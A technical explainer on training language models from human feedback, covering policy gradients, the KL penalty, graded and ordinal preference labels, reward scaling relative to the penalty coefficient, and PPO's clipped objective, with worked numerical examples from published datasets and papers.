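# Training language models on graded human feedback without PPO clipping

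## How a language model is trained on human judgements of its answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare or rate answers, their judgements are converted into numerical scores, and training shifts the model towards answers with higher scores. The method became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT this way. Most early systems used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm whose "clipping" rule limits how far one batch of feedback can push the model. Other methods, some older and simpler than PPO and some newer, do not use clipping. Several of them make direct use of graded feedback, such as a rating of four stars out of five or a judgement that one answer is "much better" rather than "slightly better" than another.

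### Tokens and whole responses

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Learning" can be a single token, but *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is more often two, "learn" and "-ing". Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a special end token or the response reaches a length limit.

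The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The policy, written π, is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is the product, 0.09, and its log-probability is about −2.4. Real responses have hundreds or thousands of tokens, so their probabilities are extremely small, and nearly all the mathematics that follows uses the logarithm.

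In reinforcement learning, a model takes actions and receives rewards, and an "action" here can be defined in two ways. In the token-level view, each token is an action, and the state in which the model chooses it is the prompt plus the text so far. In the response-level view, the prompt is the state, and the full response, also called the trajectory, is one action with one score. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the response-level version as a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which each choice has no effect on which prompt comes next.

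When a response gets a single score at the end, the total reward is the same whether we treat each token or the whole response as an action, provided that later rewards aren't discounted, which they almost never are in RLHF. The token-level view gives a reason to train a second network, the value function or critic, which estimates from each partial response how well the whole will turn out, so that different tokens can get different credit. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that this is wasted effort in RLHF because no partial response ever receives a true reward, so the whole response might as well be treated as a single action.

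The response-level method gives every token in an answer the same push, even when only part of the answer is wrong. If a ten-sentence answer has a false claim in its second sentence and gets a middling score, the tokens of the nine good sentences get the same push as those of the false one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes working out which tokens earned a single final reward as an unsolved problem. Good sentences should be reinforced more than bad ones on average, but only over many responses.

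The two views also differ when a policy trains on responses written by an earlier version of itself. A natural correction multiplies each score by the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one. Much training code instead applies a separate ratio to each token. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows that this is a first-order approximation. If each token's ratio is 1 + δₜ, the ratio for the whole response is the product of these terms, which is close to 1 + Σδₜ when the changes are tiny. Small changes to each token can still produce a large change over a long response. If each of 500 tokens becomes 0.01% more likely, the approximation gives 1.050 and the exact ratio is 1.051. If each becomes 1% more likely, the approximation gives 6 and the exact ratio is about 145.

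### The training pipeline

Before people judge a language model's answers, developers pre-train it to predict the next token in a large body of text (over 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3). The pre-trained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developers collect prompts with good responses, usually written by people or by a stronger model, and train the model to imitate those responses.

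*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that training a model to imitate reference texts penalises an invented fact no differently from a harmless synonym, since both depart from the reference. Good demonstrations are also expensive, and for qualities such as tone or tact there may be no single right answer to write down. Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

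In a clear example of this method, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI started with models fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. Labellers picked the better of two summaries, and the team published about 65,000 such comparisons. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons, using a copy of the supervised model with a new output layer that produces one number, r(x,y), for a post and a summary. Training adjusts the reward model so that the difference between two summaries' scores predicts the odds that a labeller prefers one over the other. Finally, the language model generated new summaries, the reward model scored each as a whole, and PPO raised the probability of those that scored well. Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times its size.

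The labels were noisy. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Any algorithm that later optimises the reward therefore relies on a model of judgements on which careful people differ about a quarter of the time.

These stages have since grown. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for supervised tuning and a million preference pairs. The leading recipes in 2026 also include long stages of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and training on human preferences is one of several components.

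### The objective and its penalty

The last stage needs a statement of what counts as success. The obvious candidate is the average reward of the policy's responses. Nearly all RLHF work subtracts a penalty from it:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average E runs over prompts x and over responses y that the policy generates. π_ref is the reference policy, a fixed model, usually the supervised one, that the trained policy should stay close to. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here means the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over prompts and the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy favours responses that the reference would rarely give. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. With β = 0.1, a response that the policy gives a hundred times as often as the reference does loses 0.1 × ln 100,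 or about 0.46 points of reward.

Without the reward term, the best policy would be the reference itself. The KL term is needed because the policy that maximizes reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. That would be a poor outcome even with a perfect reward model, since the policy would give the same answer to a prompt every time. It is worse with an imperfect one, which may have misjudged the response it scored highest. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives both reasons for the KL penalty, which keeps the responses varied and within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. The paper gives a third reason for tasks in which the model continued a passage in a given style. The labellers judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent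 and on topic.

On a task with a known reward, they measured higher reward and less natural text as the policy moved away from the reference. Ahmadian and colleagues also report that optimising without the KL penalty makes the model less coherent. According to Lambert, runs that go wrong produce repeated text, sudden switches of language, or mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer. He describes the penalty as still the most popular safeguard in RLHF as of 2026, though many developers switch it off when they train on problems with checkable answers.

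The penalty is a blunt instrument. It charges the same price for a departure that improves the answer as for one that exploits the reward model, and β has to be chosen by trial. It does have convenient mathematics, including an exact formula for the best policy, on which the regression methods later depend. It also fits either view of generation: Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, show that the divergence over whole responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. And one can fold it into the score, giving every response the adjusted reward

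R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

and maximising the average of R.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

To raise an average reward by adjusting the model's parameters θ, one needs its gradient, the direction in which it increases fastest. For a single prompt, and leaving the penalty aside for a moment, the average is J(θ) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y), summed over all possible responses. Only π depends on θ, so

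∇J = Σ r(x,y) ∇π(y|x)

No computer can evaluate this sum, because even 100-token responses number 128,000 to the power of 100. It is also not an average over the policy's responses, so sampling does not help yet. The way out is an identity from calculus, ∇π = π ∇log π, which puts the probability back as a weight:

∇J = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x) = E[r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x)]

The gradient of the expected score can now be estimated by sampling. The trainer generates some responses, scores them, multiplies each score by the gradient of that response's log-probability, and takes the mean. The log-probability is a sum over tokens, and standard software computes its gradient easily. This estimator is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, treat PPO and its many descendants as modifications of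 it.

An update weighted by raw rewards is noisy. Suppose three responses to a prompt are rated 7, 8 and 9. Because all three ratings are positive, the update raises the probability of every response, including the worst. Over many updates, the better responses still gain relative to the worse ones, since probabilities must add up to one, but a single batch gives very little information about which are better. Subtracting a baseline b, a typical reward for that prompt, from each response's reward reduces the noise. The result is the response's advantage. If the baseline for each response is the mean rating of the other two, the advantages are −1.5, 0 and +1.5, and the update lowers the probability of the worst response.

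Subtracting a number from every reward looks as if it should change the answer. It does not, on average, and the proof takes one line. The baseline contributes

E[b ∇log π(y|x)] = b Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = b Σ ∇π(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all responses add up to one whatever θ is. The gradient estimate stays unbiased and, with a sensible b, becomes much less noisy. This also disposes of a possible worry about reward models. Comparisons between two answers fix only differences in reward, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and the expected gradient does not depend on it.

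The proof makes two assumptions. The baseline must not depend on the response whose rating it is subtracted from, which is why the example averages the other ratings. The responses must also come from the current policy, because the proof uses π as the weight when it writes the average as a sum. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, which the current policy gives equally often, and one parameter raises the log-odds of A. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, which average to zero. If the training data instead came from an older model that gave A 90% of the time, the average over the data would be 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4. A baseline of 8 would then add −3.2 to the gradient, which pushes the probability of A down regardless of its quality. Reweighting by probability ratios removes this bias but adds noise.

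The KL penalty puts the policy inside R, so differentiating the average of R produces one extra term, −β E[∇log π(y|x)], which is zero by the same identity. REINFORCE therefore works on R without modification. However, a programmer who samples responses from the current policy and differentiates the log-ratio directly gets only this zero-mean term, which does not systematically pull the policy towards the reference. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) includes a warning that differentiating a log-ratio on fixed samples does not generally give the gradient of the divergence.

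### Where the responses come from

Training is on-policy when the current policy generates the responses, and off-policy when they come from another source, such as an earlier version of the model, a different model or human writers. The source of the responses is called the behaviour policy. Online training generates new responses as it proceeds, while offline training uses a fixed collection. Online training is on-policy in principle. Offline training is off-policy almost by definition, because the model changes as it trains on the same responses.

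In practice, training is only approximately on-policy. Lambert explains that strict on-policy training leaves expensive hardware idle, so developers generate responses on one set of chips while another set updates the model. The responses therefore come from a slightly older version of the model than the one being trained. The problem is worse for reasoning models, because a single answer can run to 100,000 tokens. Even with identical parameters, the software that generates text and the software that trains on it compute slightly different probabilities.

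Some authors apply "online" and "offline" to the human labels instead of the responses. Ziegler and colleagues compared a reward model trained once, on samples from the original model, with one they kept retraining on new judgements of the policy's output as the policy changed. In both cases the policy generated its own responses throughout. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with new judgements 71% of the time. For continuing a story in a cheerful style, they preferred the two policies about equally often. Perhaps the style task was so easy that a few thousand early labels were enough.

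In many runs, the behaviour policy and the reference policy begin as the same model, but the reference stays frozen while the behaviour policy is updated to follow the model in training. The KL penalty measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference. PPO's clip uses the model's distance from the behaviour policy to limit how much one batch can change the model.

Without PPO's clipping, training on scored responses has no rule limiting how far the model moves. REINFORCE scales its step with the advantage, so ratings out of 100 produce steps ten times as large as the same ratings out of 10 unless someone rescales them. A negative advantage lowers a response's log-probability, which has no lower bound. With fresh samples this largely corrects itself, because a response that has become improbable stops being sampled. In a fixed dataset, the same response appears on every pass,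 and each pass lowers its log-probability further.

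## Graded human feedback and how it becomes a reward

An unclipped policy update grows with the reward, so how a person's judgement is converted into a number affects what the model learns. Some judgement formats record more about the quality of an answer than others.

### Rating scales and the datasets that use them

The simplest judgement is a thumbs up or thumbs down on one answer. Public websites hold many such votes, and in 2022 Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used them in the first round of training for their reward models. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers align their models, Bai's team built comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia and used the communities' up-votes to identify the better text.

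A rating scale records how good an answer is. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an NVIDIA dataset of 37,120 samples, contractors scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (2024) applies the same scales to answers from stronger models. Its average coherence score was 3.64, so most answers scored near the top and the coherence score did little to distinguish them. Helpfulness correlated strongly with correctness (0.94) but hardly at all with verbosity (0.06).

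Ratings can also come from a language model. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected four answers to each of 63,967 prompts and had GPT-4 rate every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They gave GPT-4 a written description of each score and showed it all four answers together so that it would judge them by the same standard. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) still uses this format, and in its rubric an answer that follows its instructions with minor deviations gets a 4. Such ratings are cheap, but they reflect GPT-4's preferences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it.

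Scores on several attributes must be combined into one reward before a policy can train on them. Cui and colleagues averaged their four scores. Under a plain average, an answer with 5 for helpfulness and 1 for truthfulness gets the same reward as an answer with 3 for both, if their other scores match, so choosing the weights means judging how much each attribute matters.

Comparisons can also record how much better one answer is. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's labellers picked the better of two answers and marked it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), human comparisons for the image-handling version of Llama 3 included seven-point ratings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better)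 to +3 (the second is much better). The scale had no option for a tie, so that labellers would look hard for small differences. Ties still appear in the finished labels because the team averaged several labellers' scores and rounded. For example, labels of −1, −1 and +1 average to −0.33, which becomes 0.

Ratings and comparisons of the same answers contain slightly different information. The HelpSteer2 labellers gave both, and the difference between two helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. Yet in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, the labellers consistently preferred one answer, a preference that the five-point scale was too coarse to record.

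Some developers record how strongly raters prefer one response over another but make little use of it. Bai and colleagues used preference strength only to exclude the weakest preferences, and treated all the remaining comparisons "as binary and of equal weight" (quoted in *Decoding Alignment*).

### What a binary label leaves out

Ordinal information gives an order, such as A is better than B and B is better than C. Cardinal information also gives the sizes of the gaps in a consistent unit, such as the gap between A and B being three times the gap between B and C. Star ratings lie between the two. Four stars are better than three, but the step from three to four may not equal the step from one to two. "Much better" and "slightly better" likewise rank the gaps without measuring them. Some authors call only the bare verdict "A is better" ordinal, while others include graded comparisons.

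The standard way to get rewards from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

An answer has a 50% chance of being chosen over another if their rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is higher by 1, 88% if higher by 2 and 95% if higher by 3. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(d), where d is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one.

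In this model, the size of the gap between two responses is estimated from how often people disagree. If 73 of 100 labellers choose A over B, the estimated gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. A single vote for A is the same label whether the true gap is 0.1 or 10. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets usually have only one comparison per pair. The reward model therefore has to infer the size of the gap by generalising from other pairs. For instance, if labellers split evenly over many pairs that differ in tone, the model can learn that tone matters little.

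The strength labels carry information about how clear each preference is. *Llama 2*'s helpfulness reward model agreed with the labeller on 80.7% of the pairs marked "significantly better" and on only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better/unsure". A binary dataset records both groups as equally clear wins.

Even with unlimited votes, how often people choose an answer measures how easily they can tell it is better, which need not match how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with two pairs of answers. In the first, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other is dangerously wrong. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so Bradley–Terry assigns the two improvements about the same size.

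### Putting degree into the loss

Three modifications of the Bradley–Terry loss use strength of preference. Meta's researchers subtracted a margin m from the reward difference, with a larger m for stronger preferences, so the loss stays high until the chosen answer's reward is well above the rejected answer's. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues instead multiplied the whole loss by m, which has the same effect as showing the reward model a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once. Researchers at Apple treated strength as the probability p that the chosen answer is actually better.

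The table compares them on a pair whose reward difference d is 1. "Push" is the rate at which the loss falls as d grows, so it measures how strongly the pair drives the two rewards apart. The table uses 1 and 3 for both the margins and the multipliers, and 0.75 and 0.95 for the soft labels.

| Loss | Formula | Push, "slightly better" | Push, "much better" | Push ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | −log σ(d) | 0.27 | 0.27 | never |
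| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | 0.50 | 0.88 | never |
| Scaled | −m log σ(d) | 0.27 | 0.81 | never |
| Soft label | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) | 0.02 | 0.22 | d = 1.1 or 2.9 |

Only the soft label gives a single comparison a finite target. With the other losses, d keeps growing unless conflicting examples counteract it. The scaled loss also changes the value of d at which conflicting examples balance. Suppose half the labellers call A much better and the other half call B slightly better. The binary loss settles at d = 0, a tie, while the scaled loss settles where σ(d) = 3/4, which puts A ahead by about 1.1.

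The margin improved accuracy only slightly. With no margin, *Llama 2*'s helpfulness reward model chose correctly on 62.5% of test pairs. Margins between 0 and 1 raised this to 63.0%, and margins between 0 and 3 raised it to 62.9%. The larger margins raised accuracy most on "significantly better" pairs, from 79.1% to 80.7%, and slightly lowered it on the closest pairs. They also pushed the rewards towards two extremes, which Meta's researchers said could cause problems in the reinforcement learning that follows.

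Regression on ratings trains the reward model to predict the rating s of a single answer, without comparing it to another, by minimising (r(x,y) − s)². This fixes both the zero and the unit of the reward, which comparisons leave open, but it treats every step on the rating scale as equal.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared these methods on the same prompts and answers, training each reward model from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model must score the better of two answers higher. The binary and margin losses both reached 91.5%, the scaled loss 92.7%, regression on the helpfulness rating 93.0%, and regression on all five attributes 92.4%. The best simple recipe used both kinds of data, training a model first to predict ratings and then with the scaled loss, and scored 93.7%. This fits the finding that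 people often prefer one of two equally rated answers.

These differences are narrow, and the benchmark has since lost much of its value. By 2025 the best reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues found superficial cues in it that gave away the better answer. For example, correct solutions to mathematics problems put the final answer in a box, while incorrect ones used a different format. The methods differ more clearly in what their scores mean. The regression model's predictions typically stay between 0 and 4, where 4 stands for a perfectly helpful answer. The best Bradley–Terry model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and each is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

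### Ordinal regression with learned thresholds

With all the modified losses, someone has to decide how much stronger "much better" is than "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates this from the data using ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories such as "mild", "moderate" and "severe".

Let s be the reward difference r(x,y) − r(x,y′), and let the label z run from −3 (y is much worse) to 3 (y is much better), with 0 for a tie. One can picture a labeller who perceives s with some random error and reports the category into which the perceived gap falls. Six thresholds, ζ₋₃ < ζ₋₂ < ζ₋₁ < ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃, separate the seven categories. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, the probability of each label is

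P(z) = σ(ζ_(z+1) − s) − σ(ζ_z − s) for z = 1, 2, 3

P(0) = σ(ζ₁ − s) − σ(ζ₋₁ − s)

P(z) = σ(ζ_z − s) − σ(ζ_(z−1) − s) for z = −1, −2, −3

where ζ₄ is plus infinity and ζ₋₄ is minus infinity. The loss is −log P(z) for the label that the labeller gave. With only two categories and one threshold at zero, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss.

For example, suppose the positive thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the negative ones mirror them, and the reward difference s is 2. The most likely label is "better", with probability 0.35, followed by "much better" at 0.27, "slightly better" at 0.20 and a tie at 0.11. Labels in the wrong direction have a combined probability of about 0.08. If the label is "much better", training can raise s, lower the third threshold, or do both.

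Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a solution puts every training example in its correct interval, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. They prevent this with a penalty on the squares of the thresholds. They also prove that if people's preferences are symmetric, so that "y is much better than y′" is as likely as "y′ is much worse than y" for the same gap, the thresholds must mirror each other around zero.

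The team trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested them on RewardBench and a harder benchmark, RM-Bench. The symmetric ordinal model had the best average in 7 of the 12 combinations of language model, dataset and benchmark. A margin, scaled or soft-label model had the best average in 3 or 4 of the other 5, and another ordinal variant did in the rest. Each result comes from a single random seed, so the smaller leads could be chance.

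Predicting the strength of a preference is a more direct test of the method. On validation data from HelpSteer3, the ordinal model predicted the exact label about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. On 448 test examples from HelpSteer2, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. For comparison, the team fitted thresholds to margin, scaled and soft-label models that were already trained, and the best of these came within one level on 48.7% of the examples. Coming within one level is a weak standard because HelpSteer2's labels cluster in the middle of the scale: about 22% are ties and 33% are slight preferences. If the test examples have the same mix, always predicting a tie would come within one level about 55% of the time, which is clearly worse than the ordinal model but better than all the comparison models.

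Afsharrad and colleagues also found that the ordinal model made smaller mistakes. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly, by an average of 3.8 points of reward, while the ordinal model ranked 282 wrongly, by an average of 0.5 points. Part of the difference in size may come from the scale of the rewards, because the penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordinal model's rewards within a small range and nothing similar limits the Bradley–Terry model's.

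### Trade-offs across prompts

Whitfill and Slocum argue that no loss function can make up for binary data. They prove that no algorithm given only binary comparisons of answers to the same prompt can always find the model a developer likes best among those that training can reach.

The proof needs only two prompts. Suppose one asks for the dose of a child's medicine and the other for a wedding toast. Model A gives the right dose but a dull toast, model B gives a wrong dose but a charming toast, and training cannot reach a model that does both well. Labellers prefer A on the first prompt and B on the second. Two developers agree with both verdicts, but one values the correct dose at 100 and the better toast at 1, and so prefers model A. The other reverses these values and prefers model B. Their datasets are identical however many comparisons they collect, so any algorithm must return the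 same model to both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

The theorem concerns one developer's preferences, not the combined views of different people. It assumes that the developer can rank any two models, that the rankings are consistent and have no sudden jumps, and that mixing two models with the same third model does not reverse their order. These assumptions imply that a model's value is a sum of expected rewards over prompts. The theorem also assumes that the labels are free of noise. If labellers made random mistakes exactly as Bradley–Terry describes, repeated comparisons would reveal the sizes of the gaps in quality between responses, and the theorem would no longer apply. Whitfill and Slocum reject this solution because people can be equally sure about a trivial gap and a vital one, so how often people choose a response need not show how much the difference matters.

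The binary data contain no comparisons across prompts. Numerical scores can supply them, but so can a labeller who looks at both prompts in the example and says which model is better overall. That answer is purely ordinal, and it is enough to determine which model is better. Graded comparisons supply some of the missing information if "much better" means the same for medicine as for toasts. But the top grade has no upper limit, so a gap of 10 and a gap of 100 can both receive it.

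The trade-offs occur in practice. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples while training a model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on binary comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

Whitfill and Slocum collected cardinal judgements using a method from economics. Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, chose the better of two answers and then stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one, though no money changed hands. For some of the data, the labellers instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. They produced over 25,000 judgements and reported that naming a price took 6–10% longer per comparison. Getting a list of common data structures instead of an error message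 was worth 6.34, while getting a more formal explanation of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13. A reward model can learn from a stated price w by minimising (r(x,y′) − r(x,y) − w)², where y′ is the better answer. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this recovers the developer's preferred model if there is enough data and people value money evenly.

They tested the idea with a variant of DPO that fits the stated prices. In the cleanest experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could directly choose the one they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases.

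The result of full-scale training was less decisive. The two models favoured the better answer about equally often on held-out pairs (51.6% and 51.1%). When pairs were weighted by price, the model trained on prices scored 56.7% and the other 52.8%. The model trained on prices did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, it won 5.9% of its comparisons with GPT-4, while the other model won 3.8%. The gain is large in relative terms but amounts to only about ten prompts.

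### Labellers who use a scale differently

Critics of cardinal feedback usually object that people cannot give it reliably. On a small set of shared examples, Whitfill and Slocum's labellers agreed about 67% of the time, somewhat less than Stiennon and colleagues found for summaries. It is harder still to agree on how strong a preference is. For the HelpSteer2 comparisons, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and that penalises large differences most. The raw labels scored 0.49. The team then kept the three most similar labels for each pair, discarded pairs on which even those were far apart, and removed ties. Agreement among the remaining labels was 0.88. This filtering also removes many of the split votes that would lead a Bradley–Terry model to estimate a small gap.

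Labellers may also draw the lines between grades in different places. In HelpSteer3-Preference, most labels for general, scientific and coding prompts cluster around "better" in one direction or the other, while labels for prompts in languages other than English cluster around a tie. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that this is because a different company supplied the multilingual labellers, or because the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, may have been easier. Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI supplied the labellers who gave the more decisive labels, but it also supplied the HelpSteer2 labellers, whose labels cluster around a tie. The coding prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones, but their labels still cluster around "better".

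Labellers' use of a rating scale can also change over time. As Meta's models improved, the share of "negligibly better/unsure" labels rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" labels fell. Meta's researchers attribute this to the answers becoming harder to tell apart. The data would look the same if labellers had also become stricter about what counts as significant.

Comparing answers within a prompt corrects for some differences in how labellers use the scale. If a labeller adds a star to everything, subtracting one of their ratings from another cancels the extra star. It is harder to correct for a labeller who uses only the top of the scale. That labeller might give 4 and 5 stars to two answers that someone else would give 2 and 4, which shrinks the gap from 2 stars to 1.

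Whitfill and Slocum correct each labeller's prices by dividing them by that labeller's standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all rewards by one positive number leaves the ranking of models unchanged. But the theorem covers a single number for the whole reward function, and they use a different number for each labeller. This is harmless if all labellers judge a similar mix of prompts. If one labeller gets medical questions and another gets small talk, the correction makes the two sets look equally important, which hides the difference in importance that the prices were meant to measure.

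Learned thresholds can compensate for some distortions in the labels. Afsharrad and colleagues shifted increasing shares of the labels by one level, up to all of them, and the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean labels. But their model uses one set of thresholds for all labellers, so it cannot fit both of two labellers who use different cutoffs between grades.

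### Rescaling the reward changes β

The scale of the reward also affects how far the policy moves from the reference model. Multiplying every reward by a positive number a changes the KL-regularised objective to

a · E[r(x,y)] − β · KL = a · (E[r(x,y)] − (β/a) · KL)

Multiplying the rewards by a positive factor a affects which policy is best, because it has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient β by a. Adding the same constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged.

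Take a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B, which the reference model gives equally often. If the policy gives A with probability p, and A's reward is higher by d, the part of the objective that depends on p is

p · d − β · [p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))]

Setting its derivative to zero gives d = β ln(p/(1 − p)), so the best choice is p = σ(d/β). Suppose a labeller gives A four stars and B three. The table shows this judgement on three scales, with β = 1 in training each time.

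| Scale | Reward of A | Reward of B | Best share of A at β = 1 | β that gives a 73% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 56% | 0.25 |
| 1 to 5 | 4 | 3 | 73% | 1 |
| 0 to 100 | 75 | 50 | over 99.999% | 25 |

The policy barely changes on the first scale and almost stops giving answer B on the last. Two reward models that rank every answer identically can therefore produce very different policies at the same β. A margin loss that spreads rewards out, as Meta's did, weakens the penalty relative to the reward even if β stays the same.

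For this reason Whitfill and Slocum rescaled their prices to have the same standard deviation as Bradley–Terry rewards before comparing the two methods. Their results still depended heavily on β. At β = 0.01, the model trained on prices favoured the better answer 65% of the time, and the model trained with ordinary DPO 50%. At 0.1 the two were half a percentage point apart, and at 0.25 both favoured the better answer only 34% of the time.

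Developers can adjust β to correct a rating scale that is off by the same factor for every labeller, but not one that varies between labellers. If one labeller rates two answers 2 stars apart, and another rates an equally important gap on a different prompt as 1 star, then at β = 1 the policy gives the better answer 88% of the time on the first prompt and 73% on the second. Replacing each rating with its rank among answers to the same prompt removes the labeller's scale but also discards the sizes of the gaps.

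## PPO's clipped update, and what happens when the clip is removed

Generating responses is slow, so trainers prefer to take several gradient steps on each batch before generating another. REINFORCE does not justify this, because its formula needs responses from the current policy, and after one step the batch comes from a slightly older one. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeated steps on the same batch often led to destructively large policy changes. They designed PPO to make such reuse safe.

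### The clipped loss and its four cases

PPO compares how probable each token is now with how probable it was when the model generated it. For token t of a response, the probability ratio is

ρₜ = π(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_old(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π_old is the behaviour policy, the version of the model that produced the batch. A ratio of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more likely. With Aₜ for the token's advantage, the loss is

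L = −min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ)

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range by the nearer end of the range. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. Minimising L means maximising the smaller of the two terms, and the gradient of that smaller term takes one of four forms:

| Advantage | Ratio | Smaller term | Gradient | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
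| Positive | up to 1 + ε | ρₜAₜ | Aₜρₜ∇log π | more likely |
| Positive | above 1 + ε | (1 + ε)Aₜ | 0 | no push |
| Negative | 1 − ε or higher | ρₜAₜ | Aₜρₜ∇log π | less likely |
| Negative | below 1 − ε | (1 − ε)Aₜ | 0 | no push |

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the model generated it, and its advantage is +1.5. Once its probability has risen to 0.25, the ratio is 1.25, the unclipped term is 1.875 and the clipped term is 1.8. The smaller term is a constant, so the token gets no gradient. If other updates have instead cut its probability to 0.10, the ratio is 0.5, the unclipped term is 0.75 and the clipped term is 1.2. The smaller term now depends on the ratio, so the gradient raises the probability again. PPO takes the minimum because, with the clipped term alone, a token with a positive advantage whose ratio had fallen below 0.8 would get no gradient to raise its probability.

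PPO's clip only loosely limits how far a token's probability ratio can move. Once the ratio passes the edge of the clipping range, the clip removes that token's gradient but doesn't bring the ratio back. Updates for other tokens can still push it further out, because all tokens share the model's parameters. The clip also doesn't reduce the gradient as the ratio approaches the edge, so one large step can overshoot it.

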